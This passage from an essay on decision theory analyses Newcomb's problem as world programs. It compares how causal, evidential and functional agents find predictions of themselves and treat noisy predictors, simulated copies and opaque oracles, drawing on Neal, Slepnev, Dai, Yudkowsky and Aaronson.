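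The disagreement comes down to how many unknowns there are. A discussion titled *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* gives a recipe for a causal agent that works on world programs. (CDT is causal decision theory, and ADT is a relative of updateless decision theory.) The agent evaluates U with a limit on the number of steps in each function. If a function takes too long, the agent puts an unknown in place of its result and carries on. It ends up with a formula for the winnings, in which one unknown is its own output, and it picks the value of that unknown that makes the formula largest. In Newcomb's problem the formula is

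winnings = ($1,000,000 if *x* = ONE) + ($1,000 if *y* = TWO),

where *x* is the result of the predictor's call and *y* is the agent's own output. If *x* and *y* are separate unknowns, the best value of *y* is TWO. If they are one unknown, the formula gives $1,000,000 for ONE and $1,000 for TWO. One participant wondered about the case where both calls are to the very same function, and whether the agent would then pick one of them at random to be itself. The reply treated that as a special case, in which the agent is uncertain whether it is the real agent or the one inside the predictor.

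Whether an agent may vary a past prediction is a separate dispute. Even if the programmer decides that the agent should replace every copy of itself, the agent still has to find the copies.

### Why copies are hard to find

In U the copies are easy to find, because both calls read `A()`. Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, gives a version where the predictor runs a different program, `agent2()`, which returns the same value as the agent but needn't otherwise resemble it. An agent that searches U for its own name or code finds the actual choice and misses the prediction. If `agent2()` halts, the altered copies of U halt too, so the agent gets no sign that it has missed anything. It calculates that TWO yields $1,000 more than ONE, and takes both boxes. A reader of Nesov's post asked what was wrong with trying each action in place of the agent's call, and was told to look at this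 program.

Writing the world as a function of the agent's action doesn't help. Nesov also gives this version, in which `agent2()` still makes the prediction inside the function. The label "action" makes it tempting to treat the input as the only thing the agent controls. Nesov recommends replacing the input with the call to the agent, forgetting where the input was, and working out from scratch what depends on the agent.

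A comment under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes a world program that never names the agent. One program makes the prediction, another makes the choice, and the agent knows itself as a third. All three return the same value. A search for the agent's name finds nothing to replace, so both altered copies of the world program are identical to the original. If they halt, they return the same number, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action.

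An agent can recognize some disguised copies by ignoring spacing and renaming variables in a standard order before it compares two programs, but no method catches every copy. Suppose A returns ONE and a test T could determine for any program whether it returns the same value as A. For any program P, we can write a program Q that runs P and then returns ONE. Q returns the same value as A if P halts, and returns nothing if P doesn't halt. Applying T to Q would therefore determine whether P halts, which no program can do for every P. This is an instance of Rice's theorem.

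So A has to use a method that recognises some copies and misses others, such as searching for proofs of equivalence. When a reader asked Slepnev what his 2010 agent added to the simpler procedure of replacing every call with a constant, he answered "Admittedly, not much". He named one advantage, which was that his agent would detect an `agent2()` that provably returns the same value.

Dai had already allowed for programs that are equivalent to S without containing it, and for programs more loosely related to S. Such a program might return only the first bit of S's output, or agree with S on only some inputs. Replacing one of these loosely related programs with the action would be a mistake. For example, if the predictor called a program that always returns the opposite of A's output, A would have to substitute the opposite of the action it was testing.

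Even a perfect test for equal outputs could fail to show whether A should replace another program along with its own call. Suppose the prediction in U is made by a program B, whose only line is `return ONE` and whose programmer has never heard of A. The opaque box is full whatever A does, so TWO earns $1,001,000. If A mistakes B for a copy of itself and replaces it along with its own call, it gets $1,000,000 for ONE and $1,000 for TWO, and returns ONE. A and B then return the same value, so the test confirms the mistake. If A leaves B alone, it returns TWO, the two values differ, and the test confirms that decision too.

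A needs to know whether B would have returned something else if A had. Both programs are deterministic, so this concerns a case that can't occur. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the distinction by comparing the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which may differ in design but give the same answer to 6288 + 1048 if both work. The comparison fits a predictor because it models the agent and reasons about what the agent will do, but B does neither. This is enough to sort the easy cases, but it doesn't give A a procedure to run. Soares and Fallenstein hold that every instance of the agent's decision process must change together, and they say that no fully satisfactory formal account of this exists. Four years later, Demski and Garrabrant still listed this among the major open problems.

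### A predictor that is sometimes wrong

The predictor in U is never wrong about an agent that halts. To make it right with probability *q*, U can run the agent and then reverse the forecast with probability 1 − *q*:

```
    prediction = A()
    if random() >= q:
        prediction = opposite(prediction)
```

The altered copies are now random, so A needs the average winnings for each action. It can run each copy twice, once with the forecast unchanged and once with it reversed, and weight the results by *q* and 1 − *q*. Each call to A then causes four runs, so the two calls in U cause eight.

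The box is full with ONE written in only when the forecast is left alone, and with TWO written in only when the forecast is reversed. The average payoffs are therefore the same as in the expected-value argument, *q* × $1,000,000 for ONE and $1,000 + (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 for TWO. ONE is better if *q* × $2,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, so *q* must exceed 0.5005, as the letter-writers found. In general, if the visible box holds *K* and the full opaque box holds *M*, the threshold is ½ + *K*/(2*M*). Some writers use prizes that differ by a factor of ten instead of a thousand, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that any accuracy above 0.55 is then enough.

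At *q* = 0.5 the forecast is a coin toss. The averages are $500,000 for ONE and $501,000 for TWO, so A takes both boxes. The $1,000 difference is the same as when A holds the prediction fixed, because the agent's action no longer affects the forecast. The conditional simulator also does better than `return ONE` here.

At *q* = 0.6, ONE averages $600,000 and taking both boxes averages $401,000. Nozick assumed that everybody would take both boxes at that level of accuracy. Neal also favours taking both when the predictor is only moderately reliable, but thinks many people would take one.

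The threshold applies only if the predictor's accuracy comes from running the agent or something equivalent to it. A predictor can also be accurate because it knows how different kinds of agents usually choose. Neal discusses a game-show predictor, Cassandra, who is right 99 per cent of the time. Cassandra asks one contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant is one, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore infer before choosing that the opaque box is empty, so Cassandra's overall accuracy doesn't help her judge her own case.

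A program version of Cassandra would look up A's category in a table and return the most common action there. Because it contains no copy of A, its prediction is the same in both altered copies of U. TWO therefore comes out $1,000 ahead, and A takes both boxes even though the predictor is right for 99 programs in a hundred. An agent that doesn't know which action is most common in its category, and treats its own choice as a sign of it, would still take one box by evidential reasoning. Neal argues that this would be a mistake, and that people facing such a predictor should take both boxes. If the predictor instead simulates a person's thoughts, Neal recommends taking one box. Conditional simulation gives the same answer as Neal in each case, although Neal reasons from causal decision theory.

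## Whether the prediction may be varied with the action

When A works out what TWO would earn, it changes the prediction along with the action. The argument for allowing this has four steps.

1. In U, the predictor's call and the agent's call compute the same function.
2. A function has only one output for a given input. To suppose that this function returns TWO is therefore to suppose that it returns TWO wherever a program computes it.
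3. The predictor computes it, so supposing that the agent takes both boxes means supposing that the predictor forecast TWO.
4. An agent should choose the output that has the best result when supposed in this way. ONE gives $1,000,000 and TWO gives $1,000, so the agent should choose ONE.

Step 1 is a fact about U, but people disagree about steps 2 and 4. Suppose A returns ONE. Then both calls return ONE, and since A is deterministic, neither could have returned anything else. Asking what TWO would have earned therefore means imagining something impossible. There are two ways to do this, and the text of U doesn't determine which to use. We can imagine that the function has a different output, which changes both calls and therefore the contents of the box. Or we can imagine that only the second call returns TWO, which leaves the box unchanged but requires a deterministic program to give two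 different outputs for the same input.

### The causal objection

Causal decision theorists imagine changing only the second call, which leaves `opaque` as it was and makes TWO worth $1,000 more. The two calls agree, but the second doesn't influence the first. Similarly, tampering with one calculator's display doesn't change any other calculator, even if all of them were showing the same sum a moment before. When causal decision theorists ask what an action would bring about, they are asking about a change of this kind, made here and now, with the past held fixed.

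The obvious objection is that one-boxers end up rich, which philosophers call the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. Causal decision theorists reply that it compares people who had different boxes in front of them. A one-boxer who found a million could have left with $1,001,000 by taking both boxes, while a two-boxer whose opaque box was empty would have left with nothing by taking only that one. The one-boxer got rich because the predictor had filled the box before either of them chose. In James Joyce's version of the reply, as Yudkowsky and Soares report it, Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality, and we shouldn't think less of an agent for landing in a situation that punishes rational predispositions.

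A causal decision theorist need not conclude from this that it is bad to be a one-boxer. She too would bind herself to ONE before the prediction. She claims that the best disposition to have here is not a disposition to perform the best act, and that an agent at the boxes is choosing an act.

### Predictors and lesions

All four steps hold under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend. Under this theory, an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best outcome, whereas under causal decision theory it chooses the physical act that would. When two systems compute the same function, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on that function. The dependence holds even if the systems occasionally make errors, just as two calculators nearly always agree on a sum even though a cosmic ray might strike one of them.

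They test the idea on a problem with the same payoffs as Newcomb's. In an imaginary world, smoking doesn't cause cancer, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99 per cent of them a fatal cancer. Only 1 per cent of people without the lesion get it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. Nearly everybody thinks she should smoke. Gibbard and Harper argued that, to be consistent, a rational agent must either take both boxes and smoke, or take one box and abstain.

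A functional decision theorist takes one box and smokes. The predictor contains a model of her decision, so a different decision would come with a different forecast. The lesion contains no such model, so she holds her chance of cancer fixed when she imagines smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares support the distinction by noting that a causal agent would bind herself to take one box if offered the chance before the prediction, but would not bind herself to abstain from smoking, even before the cancer spreads. The predictor and the lesion therefore differ even by causal standards. This does not show that ONE is right in Newcomb's problem, because the causal agent accepts the commitment only when it comes before the prediction, and could consistently refuse it afterward.

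Yudkowsky and Soares respond to the charge that the predictor rewards irrationality. They concede that some problems do this. A problem could reward only agents who choose whichever action comes first in the alphabet, and nobody would adopt that as a general decision theory as a result. But Newcomb's predictor responds only to the action, so an agent only needs to predictably take one box. They add that calling one-boxing irrational assumes what is in dispute. I think this answers the complaint about unfairness, but a causal decision theorist can still object that one-boxing leaves behind the $1,000 in the visible box.

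### Acting on evidence

An evidential decision theorist can reach ONE without step 2, so she doesn't have to imagine the function having another output or decide what else would change if it did. She asks how likely the million is given each action. In U, it is certain given ONE and impossible given TWO. She can agree that her action has no effect on the box, because she denies that actions should be judged by their effects.

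The smoking lesion problem is awkward for an evidential decision theorist, since smoking is evidence that the agent will get cancer. The usual reply is the "tickle defence", which holds that an agent who feels the desire to smoke already has this evidence, and going on to smoke adds nothing to it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that versions of evidential theory that recommend smoking on these grounds also recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Neal blocks the defence with a version in which everybody wants to smoke equally and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow, so the desire to smoke is no longer evidence of the lesion. Evidential theory then seems to recommend abstaining, but Neal thinks most people would still judge smoking correct.

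Causal decision theorists remark that one-boxers could have done better. Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends evidential decision theory, answers with his "Newcomb insurance" problem, which Neal discusses at length. The visible box is empty and the opaque one holds $100 or nothing. After choosing, but before opening anything, the agent must bet on whether the predictor was right. A bet on "right" wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet on "wrong" wins $75 or loses $25.

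| Choice and bet | Total if forecast was ONE | Total if forecast was TWO |
|---|---|---|
| ONE, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| ONE, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| TWO, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| TWO, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If the predictor's accuracy is above 75 per cent, an agent who follows either theory bets "right" once the boxes are chosen, and so ends up in the first or third row. But the fourth row pays $50 more than the first whatever the forecast was, and the second row pays $50 more than the third. An agent who follows causal theory could therefore have done better too, so Ahmed concludes that the remark is no argument for causal theory.

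Neal replies that nobody could build this problem by ordinary means. An agent who reasons causally about whole strategies rejects the first and third rows, then finds that leaning towards TWO makes a forecast of TWO more likely, which makes ONE look better. Leaning towards ONE then makes TWO look better again. The agent's eventual choice is close to random, so a predictor would have to simulate its thoughts in detail to be right even 80 per cent of the time. Neal argues that with such a predictor causal theory leads to ONE and a bet on "right", as evidential theory does.

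### How early the imagined world departs

Toby Ord, commenting on cousin_it's 2009 post, pointed out that what the agent should have done depends on how early the imagined world diverges from the actual one. If the two worlds match until U's second call, `opaque` keeps its value and TWO earns $1,000 more. If they diverge before the first line, because the agent was different all along, the predictor examines a different agent and ONE earns more.

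Ord's point doesn't quite capture functional decision theory. An early departure replaces the agent with a different one, which amounts to varying the source code. Functional decision theorists keep the code fixed and vary its output, which isn't tied to a particular time. They would suppose the same thing if the predictor ran its computation after the agent had left.

In *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, Wolpert and Benford (2010) argue that the one-boxer, whom they call Fearful, and the two-boxer, whom they call Realist, are playing different games because they assign the probabilities differently. In Fearful's game, the agent sets the probability of each action, and the predictor sets the probability of each forecast given the action. In Realist's game, the predictor sets the probability of each forecast, and the agent sets the probability of each action independently of the forecast.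 With a perfect predictor, one-boxing is best in Fearful's game and two-boxing is best in Realist's.

The two descriptions can't both hold in general. If the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time about either action, as Fearful assumes, and the agent takes ONE half the time, then the agent takes ONE in 90 per cent of the cases where ONE was forecast and in 10 per cent of those where TWO was. So the action isn't independent of the forecast, which Realist requires it to be. The same conflict arises for any accuracy above one half, unless the agent always does the same thing. Wolpert and Benford conclude that the predictor's accuracy is irrelevant. That is true of the conflict between the descriptions, but accuracy still matters within Fearful's game, where the 50.05 per cent threshold applies.

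They also consider an agent that may first choose which game to play. If the predictor in Fearful's game is perfect, the agent should choose Realist's game only if the predictor in that game forecasts ONE with probability above 0.999, because the extra $1,000 has to make up for the risk of an empty box.

Neal thinks that Realist's game throws away the predictor's skill, which is what makes the problem interesting. A causal decision theorist can accept that forecasts and actions are statistically related. She believes that her action doesn't influence the forecast, so she weighs her options using the probability she gives to a full box *before* taking her own choice into account. This seems right to me, and it means that both sides can accept the same table of frequencies and still disagree about what an agent may hold fixed.

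### A predictor that somebody could build

Neal argues in an August 2026 paper that the question has stayed open for 57 years because people haven't asked how the predictor works. Ahmed had called the problem science fiction, and José Luis Bermúdez had challenged anyone to describe a full case in which the required probabilities made sense, a challenge Neal accepts.

He sets demanding conditions for a genuine Newcomb problem. The predictor must finish before the participant starts deliberating, and the participant must then have ample time to think. The predictor must be equally accurate about people who take one box and people who take two. Participants must care only about the money and know how accurate the predictor is. The hardest requirement is that nothing else a participant knows about herself, including how her deliberations are going, should change her probability that the prediction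 matches her action.

His predictor sorts people into categories and predicts their choices statistically. In one of his examples, 80 per cent of people are in a category where only 5 per cent take one box, and the other 20 per cent are in a category where 55 per cent do. Forecasting the majority choice in each category would correctly predict 73.3 per cent of one-boxers and 89.4 per cent of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, the predictor always forecasts ONE for the small category and forecasts ONE at random, with probability 0.139, for the large category. It then correctly predicts 77 per cent of each group, which is easily enough for evidential theory to recommend ONE.

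The predictor has to use some deception to get its statistics. People answer hypothetical questions differently from real ones, so it must convince its first subjects that it is already accurate, perhaps by bribing others to say so. It then repeats this with different claimed accuracies until it finds one it can achieve. Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir did something similar on a small scale. They told 40 people that a program from MIT had predicted their choice, and that 92 per cent of those who took one box had found the prize in it, against 17 per cent of those who took both. The program did not exist. Sixty-five per cent of the subjects took one box. A simple rule based on their earlier answers would have predicted about 70 per cent of the choices correctly, although the researchers found the rule using the same 40 people.

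By Neal's standard, Cassandra's contestant wasn't in a genuine case, since she could infer the forecast from her category. If a participant doesn't know her category, the advertised accuracy applies to her. If she has some relevant information but can't infer the forecast from it, the advertised accuracy can apply approximately. Suppose the predictor is 70 per cent accurate, and she knows she belongs to a category containing a fifth of the population but has no idea how people in either category choose. Neal calculates that she should put its accuracy in her own case at about 63 per cent.

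Neal defends taking both boxes here by way of an "impersonal" problem, in which the predictor makes one forecast for everybody and fills every box if most people would take ONE. Participants know that the majority is 80 per cent but not which way it goes. A participant who thinks herself typical, and at first finds both possibilities equally likely, should be 80 per cent confident of a full box after taking ONE, because

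0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

Evidential theory therefore recommends ONE. Yet everyone finds the same thing in the opaque box, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the usual objection that two-boxers end up poorer does not apply.

The same holds inside each category of the two-category example, though not overall.

| | Average for ONE | Average for TWO |
|---|---|---|
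| Large category | $139,000 | $140,000 |
| Small category | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Everybody | about $770,000 | about $231,000 |

One-boxers do far better overall because most of them belong to the small category, where the box is always full, but taking one box doesn't move anyone into that category. I find this the most persuasive case for TWO. It explains how a predictor can reward one-boxers as a group without giving any individual a reason to take one box.

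The comparison is much harder to apply to U. A predictor that runs the agent's code has, in effect, a separate category for every program, and all members of a category do the same thing. No agent with A's source code takes both boxes, so none of them does better than A by two-boxing.

### When the agent may be the copy

Neal thinks that near-perfect prediction of people would require the predictor to simulate their thoughts, and that the simulation would be conscious. As in the case cousin_it described, a person deliberating in front of the boxes then cannot rule out that she is the simulated copy, whose choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. This separate argument for ONE uses only causal reasoning. Neal had already argued along these lines twenty years earlier, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006).

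Let *c* be the agent's credence that it is the copy, and suppose that it wants the real player to have money whichever one it is. If it is real, taking ONE instead of TWO costs the player $1,000. If it is the copy, taking ONE puts $1,000,000 in the player's box. The average advantage of ONE is

*c* × $1,000,000 − (1 − *c*) × $1,000.

One-boxing has a positive expected advantage when *c*, the agent's probability of being the simulated copy, exceeds 1,000/1,001,000, or 1/1001. If there is one copy and one original, and the agent can't tell which it is, *c* is one half and the advantage is $499,500. This figure doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, because a causal agent treats the other instance's choice as fixed.

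The threshold is so low that the agent needn't be sure that the predictor runs simulations, though Neal sets aside the case where the agent is unsure. Philosophers disagree about how to assign credences when a person may be in the same situation once or twice without remembering. If the predictor runs a simulation with probability *s*, one view sets *c* to *s*/(1 + *s*) and another sets it to *s*/2. The first gives ONE whenever *s* is above 1/1000 and the second whenever it is above 2/1001, so a probability of 1/400 is enough on either view.

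The condition that the copy cares about the real player matters more. If the copy is about to be switched off and is indifferent to the real player, its choice affects nothing it cares about. The agent should then choose as if it were real, and causal theory recommends TWO. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the copy is never sure that it isn't the real participant, and because anyone who cares about her own future already cares about somebody who merely resembles her. Slight concern is enough. If *c* is one half, ONE is better as long as a dollar in the player's pocket is worth more than a tenth of a cent to the copy. The programmer determines whether A meets the condition. At both calls, A maximises the number that U returns, so the condition holds. A program written to maximise the cash from its own call would take both boxes.

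Another objection is that the copy is told something false, namely that the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. Neal grants that an agent who doubts this statement may no longer be in Newcomb's problem as usually stated. He thinks that anyone who insists on this should conclude that a near-perfect predictor is impossible. If an agent instead trusts the statement and infers that it is the real player, the copy reads the same statement and draws the same inference, so both take two boxes and the player gets $1,000. U avoids this difficulty because A doesn't need to be told anything. The text of U accurately shows two calls to A, and nothing in it indicates to either call which one it is.

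Neal doesn't extend his recommendation to artificial agents. He notes that a predictor could easily predict a program perfectly by duplicating it and its surroundings, but he doubts that the right choice for an AI must be the right choice for a person. For one thing, it is unclear whether two identical runs would produce two conscious beings or one. The calculation above doesn't require the program to be conscious, as long as it makes sense for a program to assign a credence to being the first call.

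An agent usually makes the same choice whether it reasons that it might be the copy or that it computes the same function as the copy, but not always. Suppose the predictor runs three simulations and goes by the majority. If all three are deterministic, they agree, and changing one of them alone wouldn't change the majority. A causal agent that expects the others to act as it does therefore gains nothing by taking ONE if it is a copy. It has a one-in-four chance of being the real agent, in which case TWO is worth $1,000 more, so taking TWO gains it $250 on average. Conditional simulation replaces all four calls at once and still takes ONE.

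Neal considers the case where all four participants may randomise. The player's average winnings are highest when each takes ONE with probability 0.99983, which yields eight cents more than the million. A causal agent has no reason to change that probability once the others have adopted it. Neal takes this to refute the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must make one choice. It does show that fixed actions aren't always best, but the agent does equally well by choosing a single probability for all four.

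The two routes also lead to different choices when the predictor never runs the agent. Neal's predictors either use statistics or simulate the agent, and he may be right that nothing else would predict people accurately enough. But a predictor of programs can prove from A's source code what A will return. A then cannot be a simulated copy, so *c* is zero however accurate the predictor is. A causal agent therefore takes both boxes, while an agent that accepts step 2 takes one, provided it also accepts that a proof about a function's output depends on that output as much as a second run of the function does.

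## Treating the predictor as an opaque oracle

When A can read the predictor's code, it can run the predictor, prove theorems about it, or search it for copies of A. The problem gets simpler if A can do none of this. An opaque oracle is a predictor that comes with a specification but no readable code. When the world program U queries it, it returns the action that A will take. No program in the world can run or inspect its workings, and only U may query it. With an oracle call in place of the simulation, U becomes:

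```
def U():
    prediction = oracle()          # equals whatever A returns
    if prediction == ONE:
        opaque = 1000000
    else:
        opaque = 0

    action = A()                   # A makes its actual choice
    if action == ONE:
        return opaque
    else:
        return opaque + 1000
```

A has the specification and this text, which names `oracle()` but doesn't include its code. From these, A can work out what each action earns.

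1. If A returns ONE, `oracle()` returns ONE, so the opaque box holds 1,000,000 and U returns 1,000,000.
2. If A returns TWO, `oracle()` returns TWO, so the opaque box is empty and U returns 1,000.
3. The first figure is larger, so A returns ONE.

The procedure is again conditional simulation, with the action replacing both `oracle()` and `A()`. The real U now calls A only once, so A runs two altered copies in total, instead of the four needed with the simulating predictor.

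No contradiction can arise if A halts and can't query the oracle. A's output then depends only on A's code and the text of U, and the only oracle answer that meets the specification is the one equal to that output. An agent that wants to do the opposite of the forecast has no forecast to work from. But hiding the oracle's code doesn't guarantee that A halts. A knows that the oracle's answer equals its own output, so a badly written A might try to learn the answer by running itself, and each run would start another.

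The philosopher David Lewis (1979) had described the predictor in a similar way long before. He argued that Newcomb's problem doesn't require any actual prediction, only that the million depend on the outcome of some potentially predictive process. The process could even run after the agent has chosen. Lewis imagined a computer that sends a pulse of current to a machine, which then puts the money in the box. The line `prediction = oracle()` could stand for any process of this kind.

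### Slepnev's game

Slepnev had earlier objected to leaving the predictor's method unspecified. In the comments on the April 2009 post he wrote as cousin_it, Vladimir Nesov argued that the method shouldn't concern the agent, who needs to know only that the predictor is usually right. A reader called byrnema replied that it does, because it determines which action is better. Slepnev similarly thought that without a known method, a perfectly rational agent would need a probability for every possible predictor and a great deal of computation for each.

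Later that year, Slepnev replied to Dai's proposal with a theory without the method, which he introduced as "ridiculous but rigorous". A player submits a program that picks a row of a payoff table, while a world program picks a column. The player's program receives the world program's source code. The world program calls an oracle that always returns the player's output, but doesn't receive the player's code. In Newcomb's problem, the rows are ONE and TWO, the columns are "full" and "empty", and the world program picks "full" if the oracle returns ONE. Slepnev recommended submitting a conditional simulator.

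He added that the organiser of such a tournament could build the oracle from an ordinary simulator that gets the player's code through a back door. The organiser would run the player's program once and return its output wherever the world program queries the oracle. Unlike a halting oracle, this oracle can run on an ordinary computer, but the players must not have access to it.

Slepnev used the oracle to stop naive programs from simulating the world and recursing forever. He also used it to mark the places in the world program where a prediction is made, because Rice's theorem rules out a general method for finding them in unmarked code.

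### Dai's objections

Dai saw no need for the oracle, because Dai's proposed agent finds both calls and returns ONE even when the predictor is an ordinary simulator. Programs that recurse forever are badly designed, and Dai didn't see why a theory of how AIs should decide had to accommodate them.

This is correct for an agent that finds both calls. An agent that replaces its actual choice but leaves the predictor's call running falls into the regress of execution, so Dai's answer about recursion works only if the agent can find the predictions. Slepnev also cared about bad programs because he wanted to reduce decision problems to game theory, where the rules have to cover every strategy a player might submit. He said that he couldn't make a rigorous game without an oracle. His game still assigns no payoff to a program that never returns.

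On finding the predictions, Dai replied that an AI has to judge what other programs do anyway, using methods that are sometimes wrong, and must be able to handle uncertainty about mathematical facts. Newcomb's payoffs leave a lot of room for such errors. Suppose A finds an unmarked program in the predictor's place and gives probability *r* to its output varying with A's own. Otherwise the forecast has nothing to do with A, and the box is full with some probability *f*. The average winnings are

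ONE: *r* × $1,000,000 + (1 − *r*) × *f* × $1,000,000

TWO: $1,000 + (1 − *r*) × *f* × $1,000,000.

The terms with *f* are equal, so ONE is better whenever *r* is above one in a thousand. An agent therefore doesn't need Slepnev's marks, even if it is very bad at recognising copies of itself. But it still needs some way to arrive at *r*, which Dai had left open.

Dai's last objection is the most serious. If formalising the problem takes real work, the person who does it may be solving most of the problem, when the AI's decision algorithm ought to be solving it. An AI that met such a predictor in real life would have to know to model the situation with a special kind of oracle, and Slepnev's theory gives it no way to find this out.

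The programmer's label for the predictor determines what A chooses, even when A's own code stays the same. Suppose the predictor is just the line `return ONE`, and the programmer has watched it correctly predict a long series of one-boxers. If the programmer writes `oracle()` in its place, A takes one box and gives up $1,000. The opposite mistake, treating a genuine simulator as an unrelated program, leads A to take both boxes and give up $999,000.

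Slepnev could answer that Newcomb's problem already treats the predictor as an opaque oracle. The usual statement gives the predictor's record but not its method, so anyone who specifies a simulator is also adding to the problem. This is a fair defence of the oracle as a faithful statement of the puzzle, but it doesn't help an AI that has to recognise a predictor without being told that it is one.

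### Predictors that reason about code

In reply to Dai, Slepnev suggested that Yudkowsky also preferred an oracle to a simulator. This puzzled Yudkowsky, who had said he assumed a predictor that scans the agent without simulating it, meaning one that reasons about a program without running all of it. Slepnev conceded that he might have misinterpreted Yudkowsky, and wondered whether the game needed a probabilistic oracle.

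A predictor that reasons about code is itself a program, so it takes time to run, may fail to reach a conclusion, and can be copied by an agent that has its code. If the predictor can determine what a program that counts to 10<sup>100</sup> returns, for example, the agent can do so just as easily. A diagonal agent with the code and enough time can therefore defeat the predictor by running it and doing the opposite of what it predicts. Modelling the predictor as an opaque oracle rules this out by assumption.

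Yudkowsky thought the danger was small for human players. In the thread under cousin_it's post, he suggested that somebody who first tries to work out the forecast does so to take both boxes, and that the predictor knows this. He also thought that a mind with an understandable reason for its final move is not very hard to simulate at a high level, as people do whenever they imagine what somebody else would do.

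Aaronson takes nearly the opposite position in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He argues that a reliable predictor would have to simulate the player so completely that the simulation is another copy of the player, because a player can base the decision on anything. In his example, a player remembers an irritating counsellor at summer camp, counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. To forecast that choice, the predictor would need to know about the counsellor and the candy bars.

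A commenter, Wolfgang, doubted that so much was necessary, since the predictor has to forecast only one choice and perhaps only a small part of the brain is involved. He added that if Aaronson's argument became famous, the predictor could just check whether the player knew and accepted it. Wolfgang is right about at least some programs. The counting program shows that a predictor can skip nearly all of a computation when the result doesn't depend on it. Aaronson's argument applies to a program whose output depends on every step and whose code offers no shortcut.

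### What the agent and the predictor can hide

The opaque box in the original puzzle hides the forecast from the agent, but an agent with the predictor's code could still compute it. Hiding the code prevents this, though it makes no difference if the boxes are transparent. The version of U with an oracle call hides both the box's contents and the code, so A can neither see the value of `opaque` nor run the program that determined it.

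Neither measure stops A from predicting its own output. If A concludes that it will return ONE, it can infer from the specification that the box is full. If its programmer has added a line telling it to take both boxes in that case, A then returns TWO, so its conclusion was false and the box is empty. The conditional simulator avoids this mistake because it returns the better action as soon as it has compared the two figures. cousin_it noticed a similar difficulty for people. Any introspection gives a player a little information about what the predictor found, so a predictor that excluded everyone with such information would have no players.

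An agent can hide something too, by choosing with random numbers that the predictor never sees. The predictor can then know the probability *p* that A takes ONE, but not which action A will take. Suppose it fills the box with the same probability *p*, using its own random numbers. There are four possible outcomes.

| Opaque box | A's action | Probability | Winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | ONE | *p*² | $1,000,000 |
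| Full | TWO | *p*(1 − *p*) | $1,001,000 |
| Empty | ONE | *p*(1 − *p*) | $0 |
| Empty | TWO | (1 − *p*)² | $1,000 |

Multiplying each probability by its winnings and adding the results gives

1,000,000*p*² + 1,001,000*p*(1 − *p*) + 1,000(1 − *p*)² = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*).

Aaronson uses this calculation to show that a player can't escape the problem by flipping a coin. At *p* = 0.5, the forecast is right only half the time and A averages $500,500. The average rises by $9,990 for every percentage point added to *p*, so A should take ONE with certainty (*p* = 1).

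Because the two boxes contribute separately to A's payoff, the average payoff doesn't depend on whether the forecast matches the action on a particular occasion. Private randomness therefore makes the predictor less accurate without increasing A's average payoff.

When a reader raised quantum randomness in the brain, Aaronson replied that it wouldn't change this, because the predictor needs only the probabilities. It could calculate them if it knew the quantum state of the player's brain. He conceded that learning this state might violate the no-cloning theorem, which forbids copying an unknown quantum state.

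The best *p* does depend on how the predictor treats agents that randomise.

| What the predictor puts in the opaque box | A's average winnings | Best *p* |
|---|---|---|
| The million, with probability *p* | $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*) | 1 |
| *p* × $1,000,000, every time | the same | 1 |
| Nothing, if A randomises at all | $1,000 × (1 − *p*), or $1,000,000 if *p* = 1 | 1 |
| The million, if *p* is above ½ | $1,000,000 + $1,000 × (1 − *p*) above ½, otherwise $1,000 × (1 − *p*) | just above ½ |

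The third rule is Nozick's. Under the last rule, an agent with *p* = 0.501 has a full box every time and averages $1,000,499. The agent gains $499 by hiding its choice, because this predictor responds only to which action is more likely.

### What the oracle's guarantee covers

If the predictor is an opaque oracle, A does not have to search for copies of itself, and the game stays free of contradictions. But A has to rely on a guarantee that it cannot check, and that guarantee has to cover more than one run of U.

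A device that always answers ONE would match A's output whenever A returns ONE, even though its answer doesn't depend on A. The guarantee excludes such a device only if it covers every program a player might have submitted, as it does in Slepnev's game. Under that guarantee, even a causal decision theorist who has yet to submit a program would submit `return ONE`.

Once A is running, its code is fixed, and a guarantee about other programs doesn't directly establish what would happen if A returned something else. Replacing both `oracle()` and `A()` with the same action therefore assumes that the oracle's answer would change along with A's output. Wolpert and Benford would locate the disagreement in this assumption, since they trace the two recommendations to different Bayes nets, which are diagrams of how the probabilities of some things depend on others. The specification requires two values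 to be equal, which is compatible with more than one such diagram.

*Evidential Decision Theory via Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore and Román, 2023) represents the agent and the predictor as random processes and defines the predictor by a constraint that its forecast must match the agent's action. The visible box holds 1, and the opaque box holds 1,000 when full. If the agent and the predictor each start out equally likely to pick ONE or TWO, each of the four combinations has probability ¼. The constraint removes the two in which they differ. In the remaining two, ONE yields 1,000 and TWO yields 1, so the model recommends ONE.

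Di Lavore and Román present this as evidential decision theory. The constraint would look the same if a gene produced both the forecast and the action. A programmer who wants A to take one box in Newcomb's problem but to smoke in the lesion problem has to supply more than a guarantee that the forecast matches the action.

A causal agent can read the same specification and still take both boxes, because it treats `oracle()` as an unknown that its action can't influence. If the oracle is a primitive device, the agent doesn't need to see its code, because it would take both boxes whatever the oracle returned. But if the organiser may have built the oracle from a simulator, an agent that can't see the code can't rule out that it is the simulated copy, so Neal's causal argument for taking one box applies.

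## Proving the consequences of each action with a halting oracle

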